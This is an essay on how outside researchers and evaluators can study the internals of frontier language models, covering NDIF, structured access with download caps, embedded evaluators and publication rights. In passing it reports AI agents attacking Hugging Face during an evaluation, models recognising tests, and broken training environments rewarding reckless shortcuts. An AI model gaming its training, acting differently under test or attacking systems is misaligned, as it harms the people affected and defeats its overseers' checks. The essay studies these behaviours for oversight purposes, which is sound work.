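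The advocates have therefore gained a research programme and more computing power for general use, but not the access standard or the reserved computers that Bau and colleagues asked for. AI Forge's cloud credits come closest to the reserved computers. NDIF still depends on a grant that ends in about 17 months.

### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

Most people use closed models, and researchers can't use NDIF to see what happens inside those. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation. They think companies could adopt the same design for closed models. Until one does, the value of open models depends on what a researcher wants to know.

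Open models are very useful for testing interpretability methods. Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs came from an open Gemma model and gave every company using SAEs a reason to compare them with simpler tools. A method that works on a small open model can still fail on a large closed one. But if a method fails on an open model, where anyone can check the result, it needs strong evidence from elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

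It's harder to say whether the mechanisms themselves carry over. Claude may handle verb agreement with as few neurons as Llama 3.1 8B does, but nobody can tell from Llama which neurons those are, or whether the number is even roughly the same. Researchers could make a better guess by repeating the experiment on Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. If the results were similar across all four models, despite their different developers and training data, a completely different result in Claude would be surprising. Private funders have little reason to pay for this kind of dull but useful work, and a shared service makes it cheaper.

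Some findings about one model don't transfer to others at all. Research on Qwen would not have revealed Claude Mythos 5's awareness of its own transgressions. It also would not reveal a hidden flaw that a developer accidentally introduced when training a different model.

Open models keep catching up with closed ones, so outsiders will probably be able to study most worrying behaviours eventually. If open models learn to recognise tests as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, for example, any university with enough hardware will be able to look for the direction in the activations responsible for this. But Anthropic had to decide whether to release Sonnet 4.5 long before that. Work on open models can give a company better tools for such a decision, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the company used them properly.

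Researchers also tend to study the same few open models. Arora and colleagues, the Fudan team and Goodfire all chose Llama 3.1 8B. This makes their results easy to compare, but any quirk of that model could affect all three. A public facility could correct for this by hosting a varied set of models, including some that nobody would choose for convenience. NDIF can already do part of this, since users can ask it to load other open models on demand.

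### Open weights and public provision

The other objection is that open weights are not public provision, because the developer sets the terms. Before NDIF runs an experiment, it relies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to confirm that the developer has authorised the user. A public service built on company models can therefore lose its supply of new models for reasons unrelated to research.

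A project funded by the NSF and the chip maker NVIDIA comes closer to public provision. They are putting $152 million into open models for science, Wells reports in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, on NVIDIA's own blog. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which will build the models, has published the weights, training data and code for its earlier language models. If it does so again, researchers will be able to trace what they find inside a model to the text it learned from, which no one outside Alibaba can do with Qwen.

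The project has its own limits. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in it, because the company makes money when people run open models on its chips. The budget is nearly 17 times NDIF's grant but a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend on computing, so Ai2's models will probably stay well behind the frontier. They should be excellent for studying how training shapes a model, but less useful for studying behaviours that appear only in the most capable models.

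If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the models already released would still be available. Llama 3.1 405B fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a public facility could keep it running for years on the same GPUs. Researchers could go on improving their methods, but their results would become less relevant each year to the models people use. To stay close to the frontier, a public service would need either a steady supply of new models from companies or a training budget many times the size of NDIF's grant.

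## The case for supervised outside access to closed models

Structured access is a compromise between publishing a closed model's weights and keeping outsiders away from its internals. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a trusted host controls, and approved outsiders run their experiments there.

### From research logins to a shared service

*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early post on structured access from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers get. At the time, OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and the post suggested that a neutral third party could make such decisions instead.

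In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access researchers needed. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and seeing background information such as the training data. Most evaluations at the time needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, since it often required both inspecting and modifying internals. Researchers had dropped some projects on behaviours that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get suitable models.

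Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. The core features they listed were more information about the model, the probabilities behind its outputs, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of related models. None of these would let a researcher read the model's activations. The two thought access to internals could become essential if interpretability produced reliable, standard methods, and their interviewees disagreed about how attainable such methods were.

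That condition is a little circular, because outsiders can't show that a method is reliable on closed models without trying it on them. Waiting is also harder to defend now that Anthropic uses white-box results in its own safety assessments. But the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest that the field still hasn't produced the standard methods Bucknall and Trager had in mind.

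*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes extending NDIF's design to closed models. Bau objects to both of the usual ways of releasing a model. Closed releases keep outsiders from studying the largest systems, and nobody can recall an open model once it is released. After Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make sexual images of children, and the company had no practical way to stop them. If a model stays on a server, its provider can update it or cut off a user.

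Bau imagined a network of providers, some specialising in protecting closed models from theft and others serving as neutral hosts. A neutral host would also reassure companies that build products on a model, since they don't like giving their own training data to a developer that might compete with them.

With a neutral host, the developer would have to keep its most valuable asset on somebody else's machines, so most developers would probably prefer to run the service themselves. They would then also decide who gets access, which is the problem GovAI proposed in its post that a third party should solve.

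### How a download cap protects the weights

A user who could carry the weights away a little at a time would eventually own the model. Bau's main safeguard is a limit on how much data can leave the service. If a model has N weights of b bytes each, and r bytes can leave each day, copying it takes at least

T = N × b / r

days. A trillion weights at two bytes each occupy 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would be obsolete, and the provider would have had a long time to notice.

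The cap limits how much data leaves, so it works however a thief disguises the data. But it has to apply to all users together, because 100 accomplices with separate allowances of 1 gigabyte a day could copy the model in 20 days. Bau's memo therefore measures the time against the combined bandwidth of every user. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which would cut the 2,000 days to 500.

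How much the same limit restricts honest researchers depends heavily on what they want to export. The figures below assume two bytes per number and 8,192 activations per token at each layer, as in Llama 3.1 70B. A closed frontier model may well have more.

| What leaves the service | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe for one layer | 16 kilobytes | About a second |
| An SAE with about 65,000 latents | 2.1 gigabytes | 2 days |
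| The weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 2,000 days |
| One layer's activations for 2 billion tokens, to train an SAE | 33 terabytes | About 90 years |

Exporting the training data for one SAE would take about 16 times as long as stealing the whole model. An export cap that stops thieves would therefore also stop researchers from training SAEs on their own computers. Researchers would have to train the SAEs on machines next to the model and export only the finished dictionary. They would still need the service whenever they ran the dictionary on new text.

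Bau and colleagues acknowledged this in their proposal to the White House, writing that outsiders would need enough secure computing power inside the service and stable, neutral rules of access. It is difficult to decide who should pay for this. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should make sure outside examiners have enough computing power, for example by giving them credits. This can be expensive. METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free model access, and it involved no work on activations. A developer that funds outside examiners can also withdraw the funding. A public grant avoids that problem, but then taxpayers subsidise the inspection of very rich companies. A compulsory fee on developers, with somebody else deciding how to spend it, seems fairer than either.

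### Secrets that fit in a few bytes

A download cap can't protect details that a researcher can simply remember. Anthropic wouldn't reveal even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but a user who can read activations from every layer learns how many layers the model has and how long each list of activations is. The outline that NNsight loads on the researcher's own computer reveals the same details. Developers would have to hide some of that outline or trust users to keep it confidential.

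The cap also would not stop a rival from collecting outputs to train a cheaper imitation, because 1 gigabyte holds around 250 million tokens of text at about four bytes per token. But ordinary customers can already buy outputs, which limits the risk that a research service would add.

Structured access therefore also needs contracts, identity checks and logs of what each user did. These controls are less exact than the arithmetic, and they give the developer more power over outsiders. Most of the arguments in 2026 have been about these controls.

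### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can host outsiders in-house instead of building a remote service. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did.

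A week later, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators wanted in return. It asks for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. It also asks for several evaluation organisations at each company, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Stephen Casper and several people from Transluce signed it.

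In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

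The exception for architecture matters more for interpretability than for most other work, because activations reveal the details it covers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The six evaluators also must not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

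thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it hasn't entirely survived contact with reality, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. That seems fair. An employee on Anthropic's interpretability team could hardly do the job without knowing the architecture.

Team size is another limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, whereas large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. Evaluators can use AI agents to get through more material, as METR did at OpenAI, but they then also depend on the company for good agents.

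METR may also be turning into a single point of failure. It investigated OpenAI's agents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and is the only evaluator at Anthropic's highest level of access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. These groups can catch problems METR misses only if they get similar access and use different methods.

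### What evaluators may publish

Amodei's September essay led to a dispute over who would control the evaluators' reports. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have editorial independence. But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. By October 8, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

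The companies were worried that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

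Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside access in Anthropic's October terms. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. At the top level, METR gets employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

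Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence from an outside report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

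In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. This is a serious reason for the redactions, and it could also apply to interpretability if a finding about a model's internals showed competitors how to train a better one.

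The arrangement still gave the public an assessment other than the company's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data, so its disagreement carries more weight than that of a critic without such access. Readers do have to trust METR about the details.

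Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

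### Government institutes and licensed auditors

Anderljung and colleagues offer four questions for comparing embedded teams with the alternatives: who selects and pays the examiners, who sets the questions, who grants access, and who decides what happens to the results. In their view, whoever controls access can veto the whole exercise. By these criteria, METR's team is less independent than its publishing rights suggest, partly because Anthropic chose METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, but it uses access and tokens that AI companies provide, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

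A government institute doesn't need a company's money. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, and a state can vet its staff and guard secrets better than most nonprofits. But the institute tests these models because developers let it, and a government may have its own reasons to withhold a finding, particularly one about weapons or cyberattacks.

Licensed auditors would have legal backing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), under the testing principle government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block a model's release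 or even its training. Companies would share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it.

| Examiner | Depth of access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, but architecture only with special approval | Takes no pay, but Anthropic chose it and provides the access | Yes, apart from redactions in agreed categories |
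| Limited reviewers, such as SecureBio | One limited review | Anthropic grants the access | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Government institute | Usually a model before release | Public money, but voluntary access | The government decides, subject to any agreement with the company |
| Licensed auditor, as Amodei proposes | Depends on the law | A government licence and a legal mandate | Sensitive findings may go only to regulators |

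Hot Air opposes the whole plan, arguing that the evaluators belong to the same social and funding circles as Anthropic, so government licences would hand control of the industry to Anthropic's friends. The piece relies mostly on guilt by association, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is evidence against its claim. Still, a licensing system should take into account who funds an evaluator and where its staff used to work. Licensing groups that don't share Anthropic's outlook would also help, for the same reason that having examiners with different methods does.

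Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This is a weakness, because a company that does the hiring can choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Anderljung and colleagues point to Enron, whose auditors missed a continuing fraud partly because they weren't independent of its management. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning auditors itself.

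### What the laws require

The new American state laws do little to open closed models to outsiders. The Decoder describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which a company can do without showing anyone its models' activations.

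Even SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. It covers "critical safety incidents", which, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not qualify, because it happened during an evaluation and nobody was hurt.

SB 315 goes further than the other two. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an audit requirement doesn't necessarily include a right to inspect a model, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework by reading records and interviewing staff. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) isn't law, so outsiders can't rely on it for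 access either.

The European Union's Code of Practice for the largest models expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't make clear what that means. Amodei's phrase "employee-like access" could be unclear too if Congress adopted it, because many employees at an AI company never work with activations. A law would help interpretability more if it specified which internals an evaluator may read and change.

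### Outside white-box work so far

There seems to be no published case of an independent team running its own experiments on the activations of a closed frontier model.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. This access was unusually deep, since customers often see only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. But written reasoning is still a model output, and it may be incomplete.

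METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended mainly on documents and data. For an earlier report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the October 2026 assessment, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR had transcripts but couldn't run the main model.

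The team now inside Anthropic has the best chance of going further, since it has internal tools and can ask for architectural details. OpenAI's reported talks with Goodfire could also give outsiders access to a closed model's activations. But a company that OpenAI owned, or that depended on OpenAI for business, would be a poor independent check.

Companies could start with a much smaller test than a full research service would allow. An evaluator could write a few thousand new passages, some about manipulation and some about chess, and ask Anthropic to run its SAE on them. Anthropic would return only the strength of the latent called "strategic manipulation" on each passage. The result would fit in a few kilobytes and needn't reveal the layer, the size of the model or anything about how Anthropic trained it. The evaluator would find out whether the latent responds to manipulation, as its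 name suggests. Anthropic could in principle return false numbers, but evaluators who already work on site could watch the test run.

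## The case for keeping the work inside AI companies

Anthropic's own researchers could run that test in an afternoon, without a contract or supervision. This kind of convenience is a big part of the case for leaving the most sensitive interpretability work to AI companies. Proponents argue that research on the internals of closed frontier models should stay inside the companies that build them, though hardly anyone says that outsiders should stay out of the field altogether.

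That claim can mean that the work has to happen where the weights are, on machines the developer controls, or that the developer's employees have to do it. METR's evaluators at Anthropic meet only the first condition, since they use the company's offices and computers but are not its employees.

### Amodei's 2025 essay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between AI's growing abilities and people's understanding of how it works. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would very probably detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as doctors do with an MRI. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but worried that enormously powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most model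 problems reliably by 2027.

With 2027 less than a month away, that goal looks distant. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

In his 2025 essay, Amodei calls interpretability a natural fit for academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. He wants many more of them to work on it, especially neuroscientists. He also complains that parts of academia resist the field, citing reports that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a popular workshop on what looked like a pretext.

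Amodei also urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and appeals to their self-interest. He says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers have to explain their decisions, as mortgage lenders do, and that competitors who don't like this should invest too.

In his essay, Amodei argues for more interpretability research everywhere. Most of the reasons for keeping the sensitive part of that research in-house come from what companies have written about security, training and engineering.

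### Stolen weights and trade secrets

In July 2026, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, but warned that developers can't recall released weights or easily monitor their use. Theft has much the same effect, and the developer may not know it has happened.

Anthropic appears to take this risk seriously. It moved the main training run for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei denied a security incident was the reason. Such a delay sets a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a policy statement.

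Everyone with access to the weights is someone a thief could bribe, trick or hack. Suppose each such person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a leak, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Who has access to the weights | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 employees | 0.50% |
| 50 employees and 6 evaluators | 0.56% |
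| 50 employees and 500 outside researchers | 5.4% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of people involved. Adding six evaluators barely changes it, while adding 500 researchers multiplies it by more than ten. Each outsider may also pose more risk than an employee, because a company can more easily vet, monitor and dismiss its own staff. If each of the six evaluators were ten times as likely as an employee to cause a leak, the total risk would be about 1.1%, double the original but still far below the figure for 500 researchers.

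Most interpretability researchers don't need a copy of the weights, since they could use a remote service with a download cap. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the work on well-guarded machines and limit direct access to the weights, but a much weaker reason to require everyone who uses those machines to work for the developer.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because people can remember them. Anthropic says information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). If evaluators can't see that information, they may miss part of the risk.

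Employees, too, can take secrets with them when they move to another company. Their employers accept this risk because they need the talent, and they use confidentiality agreements to limit the damage. Companies could treat evaluators the same way, although an evaluator who works with two rivals at once is a greater worry than an employee who changes jobs every few years.

### Findings that make models more capable

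Understanding how a system works usually makes it easier to improve. If researchers publish a basic insight into language models, developers may use it to build more powerful ones, and the researchers can't take it back. Some findings could also help people bypass a model's safeguards.

The best-documented example is induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it last time. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model continue "Ada" with "Lovelace".

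*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces this finding's influence on H3, a language model design that replaces most of the attention mechanism with a substitute that needs less computation. H3's designers explained how attention solves a simple recall task, and credited the induction heads paper with inspiring their explanation. The computation attention requires grows with the square of a text's length, n², while the computation for H3's substitute grows roughly with n log n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 therefore multiplies the computation by 100 for attention, but only by about 13 for the substitute. The designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited interpretability research.

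The case study's author doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer. That seems reasonable, since an acknowledgement in a paper doesn't show that the designers needed the earlier finding.

Christopher Potts of Stanford sees a much wider influence. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that sustained study of attention has led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. One topic was attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Potts was defending interpretability against people who call it useless, but the same evidence could support keeping findings secret. However, he counts informal analysis as interpretability, so his examples are weaker evidence about the risk of publishing a dictionary or a circuit.

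The hardest part of the debate over publication is judging whether future interpretability work will advance capabilities. It may have had little effect so far only because the tools aren't very good. Better tools would probably help people make models more capable as well as safer. A few findings are likely to matter far more than the rest, so a run of harmless papers doesn't prove that the next one will be safe to publish.

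Secrecy also has large drawbacks. Other researchers can't correct a result they haven't seen, and software improves when many people use it and report problems. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on making models more capable, so each useful paper may help interpretability more than it helps capabilities. Secrecy would also undermine Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says the company hoped from the start that competitors would adopt the safety techniques it published.

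A sensible publication policy would depend on the finding. A probe that detects deception reveals little about how to train a better model, so researchers can usually publish it. If they discover why some designs learn faster, they might first tell only a small group they trust. The members of that group don't all need to work for one company, since university and government researchers can also agree to keep findings confidential.

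AI companies are poorly placed to guard findings that could make models more capable. If Anthropic keeps such a finding secret, its competitors don't benefit, but Anthropic still can. Anthropic's brochure *Unlocking AI understanding* already presents interpretability to business customers as a future source of better control over models and of audit trails for regulators. Those are respectable uses, but a company that sells models will find it hard to promise to use a discovery only for safety. People who don't build frontier models could make that promise more easily. The worry about capabilities therefore supports limiting who sees some findings, but if anything it counts slightly against leaving those findings to company employees.

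### Working beside the training run

AI companies also have the most interesting models to study. In September 2026, Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI development goes right and wrong. He wrote that studying the alignment risks of 2023 models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. *The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. A shortage of computing power or a badly botched training run could therefore set back safety research as well as the business.

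Company staff can also trace how a model developed a behaviour. Suppose a finished model takes reckless shortcuts, and the company saved 1,000 versions of it during training. Researchers can test the middle version, see whether it already takes the shortcuts, and then search the earlier or later half in the same way. If the behaviour never disappears once it has started, about ten tests will find where it began, because each test halves the number of versions left to search. The researchers can then read the data used to train the model just before that point. Outsiders who have only the finished model can study the shortcuts but can't do this search.

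Anthropic has had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less serious. According to Infobae, Amodei attributed them partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Each environment is a practice task with its own scoring, and a broken one can reward a model for the wrong thing. An outsider might discover the resulting behaviour, and even the activations behind it, but would need training records to trace it to the faulty tasks.

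The public learns very little about training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from outside suppliers and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated. Those categories are too broad to help a researcher trace the origin of a particular latent.

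This is the best argument for doing the work inside the companies, because a copy of the finished model isn't enough here. But Amodei himself wants outsiders to look at training. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it claims to. Employees will still know things that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed and why. An evaluator can learn some of this by talking to them, as METR's team may now do at Anthropic.

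Working very close to training also has a drawback, which Amodei points out in a footnote to the 2025 essay. He compares interpretability to a test set, the examples engineers hold back from training so they can check a model fairly afterwards. If they train a model to produce good-looking interpretability results, those results stop being an independent check, so Amodei says developers should be very hesitant to train on them. He also warns against repeatedly using the results to adjust the same training run, because information about the test gradually leaks into the model.

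A small calculation shows why repetition is a problem. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing a scan by luck. If the company changes something and scans again, up to 20 times, without ever fixing the flaw, the chance that some version passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%, assuming the scans are independent. The final result would look like a clean bill of health. Something similar has already happened to another safety check, since Anthropic accidentally trained two models against their own written reasoning.

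A company can reduce this risk by separating one interpretability team from the people who train the model. An outside team would be harder for an impatient manager to overrule, and it could record how many scans were run before one passed. It may be best for employees to use interpretability to improve a model while outsiders hold back some tests until the end.

### Acting before release

When a company's interpretability team finds a problem before release, the company can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch, whereas a university team that finds the same problem in a released model can only warn people.

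Anthropic has practised this kind of detection. In one exercise, colleagues planted a flaw in a model and several teams tried to find it. According to Amodei, more than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. If a team found a flaw in a real model, it would already know the people who could fix it and would not have to negotiate access.

Speed is an advantage, but employees don't always use it. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, saw no need to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, despite an early warning. Amodei has written that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The requirement matters a good deal. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, but InfoCom notes that Anthropic itself plans to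 try a wait of only 14 days.

Some critics think voluntary restraint of this kind isn't enough. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Representative Greg Casar wrote in response to Amodei's proposals, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, which goes well beyond interpretability. But his complaint applies here too, because a company that finds a flaw in a model can still release it.

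Although only the developer can change the model, an outside evaluator embedded in the company can also find flaws. An evaluator who sees the same activations on the same day as the company's researchers can report a flaw to the same manager. If the manager does nothing, the evaluator may be able to tell the public, as far as their contract allows. This argument therefore supports giving whoever does the work early access and some power to make the company respond.

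### Engineering that grants seldom cover

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how much of the interpretability team's research is data processing. One problem was shuffling the activations used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which may otherwise learn patterns that come only from their original order.

With a small dataset this is trivial. But by the time of an early paper on a tiny model, Anthropic had 100 billion data points of about one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. At first, the team split the work into separate jobs, each of which produced one slice of the shuffled data. To collect its slice, every job had to read the whole dataset. If one job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, 100 terabytes needs 1,000 jobs, and between them they read

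1,000 × 100 terabytes = 100,000 terabytes

The shuffle eventually took days. The team then switched to a method in which each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files. The jobs' first files together contain the first hundredth of the final order, their second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. The team repeats this on each hundredth until the pieces fit in memory. Three passes are enough for 100 terabytes, so the jobs read about 300 terabytes in total, less than a three-hundredth of what they read before.

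Labelling the latents caused similar problems. For each of several million latents, the team had to search 100 million tokens for the passages that activated it most strongly, plus a random sample of passages that activated it more weakly. These activations were scattered across the dataset, so the team needed an extra stage to gather them.

Anthropic had 18 people on its interpretability team at the time and wanted to hire at least five more senior engineers and two managers. It expected engineering to be one of the field's main bottlenecks. A university group would have trouble matching this. Salaries are one obstacle, but engineering improvements such as faster data shuffling also make weak thesis topics, and a three-year grant rarely covers several senior engineers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that when he and his colleagues first studied how models improve with scale,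 a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, roughly the level of an academic grant. Models now cost far more.

But a group can pay for good engineering without owning the model it studies. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes similar work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that Goodfire didn't build. Goodfire's engineers started from SGLang, free software for running large models efficiently. SGLang merges requests from different users, breaks up long texts and spreads the model over eight GPUs, so it's easy to lose track of which activation belongs to which token. The engineers added code that records where each activation came from and copies it out without stalling the model.

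The system processed about 14,000 tokens per second on one server with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten such servers could collect one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours. A simpler method would take nearly a week on the same hardware. Goodfire used the data to train an SAE and then altered the model's reasoning while the model was running.

Anthropic's experience is therefore a good argument for teams with plenty of money and professional engineers, but it doesn't show that those teams have to work for the model's developer. A well-funded public laboratory could employ the same kinds of people if it paid them enough to stay, though to study a closed model it would need access to the servers running it.

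### What companies give back

Companies share some of the results of this engineering with outsiders, such as Google's and Alibaba's dictionaries and Anthropic's circuit-tracing library. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work on that library, so the company gave outsiders experience as well as tools.

Anthropic has offered to fund outside groups that build tests of AI models' capabilities and safety. The Stack reported that it was unclear how the company would share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Outsiders can often run such tests without seeing a model's internals, so the funding does little directly for interpretability.

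Outsiders can sometimes lead joint research. AE Studio, a software consulting and alignment research company, led a project with Anthropic's researchers on training models in modules, so that certain dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, is stored in separate parts that the developer can remove before release (AE Studio, 2026). In tests, one model trained this way did as well as several models trained separately. This isn't interpretability research, and the account comes from AE Studio's press release. But if the method works on frontier models, developers could safely publish the weights of stronger models, which outsiders could then study without anyone's permission.

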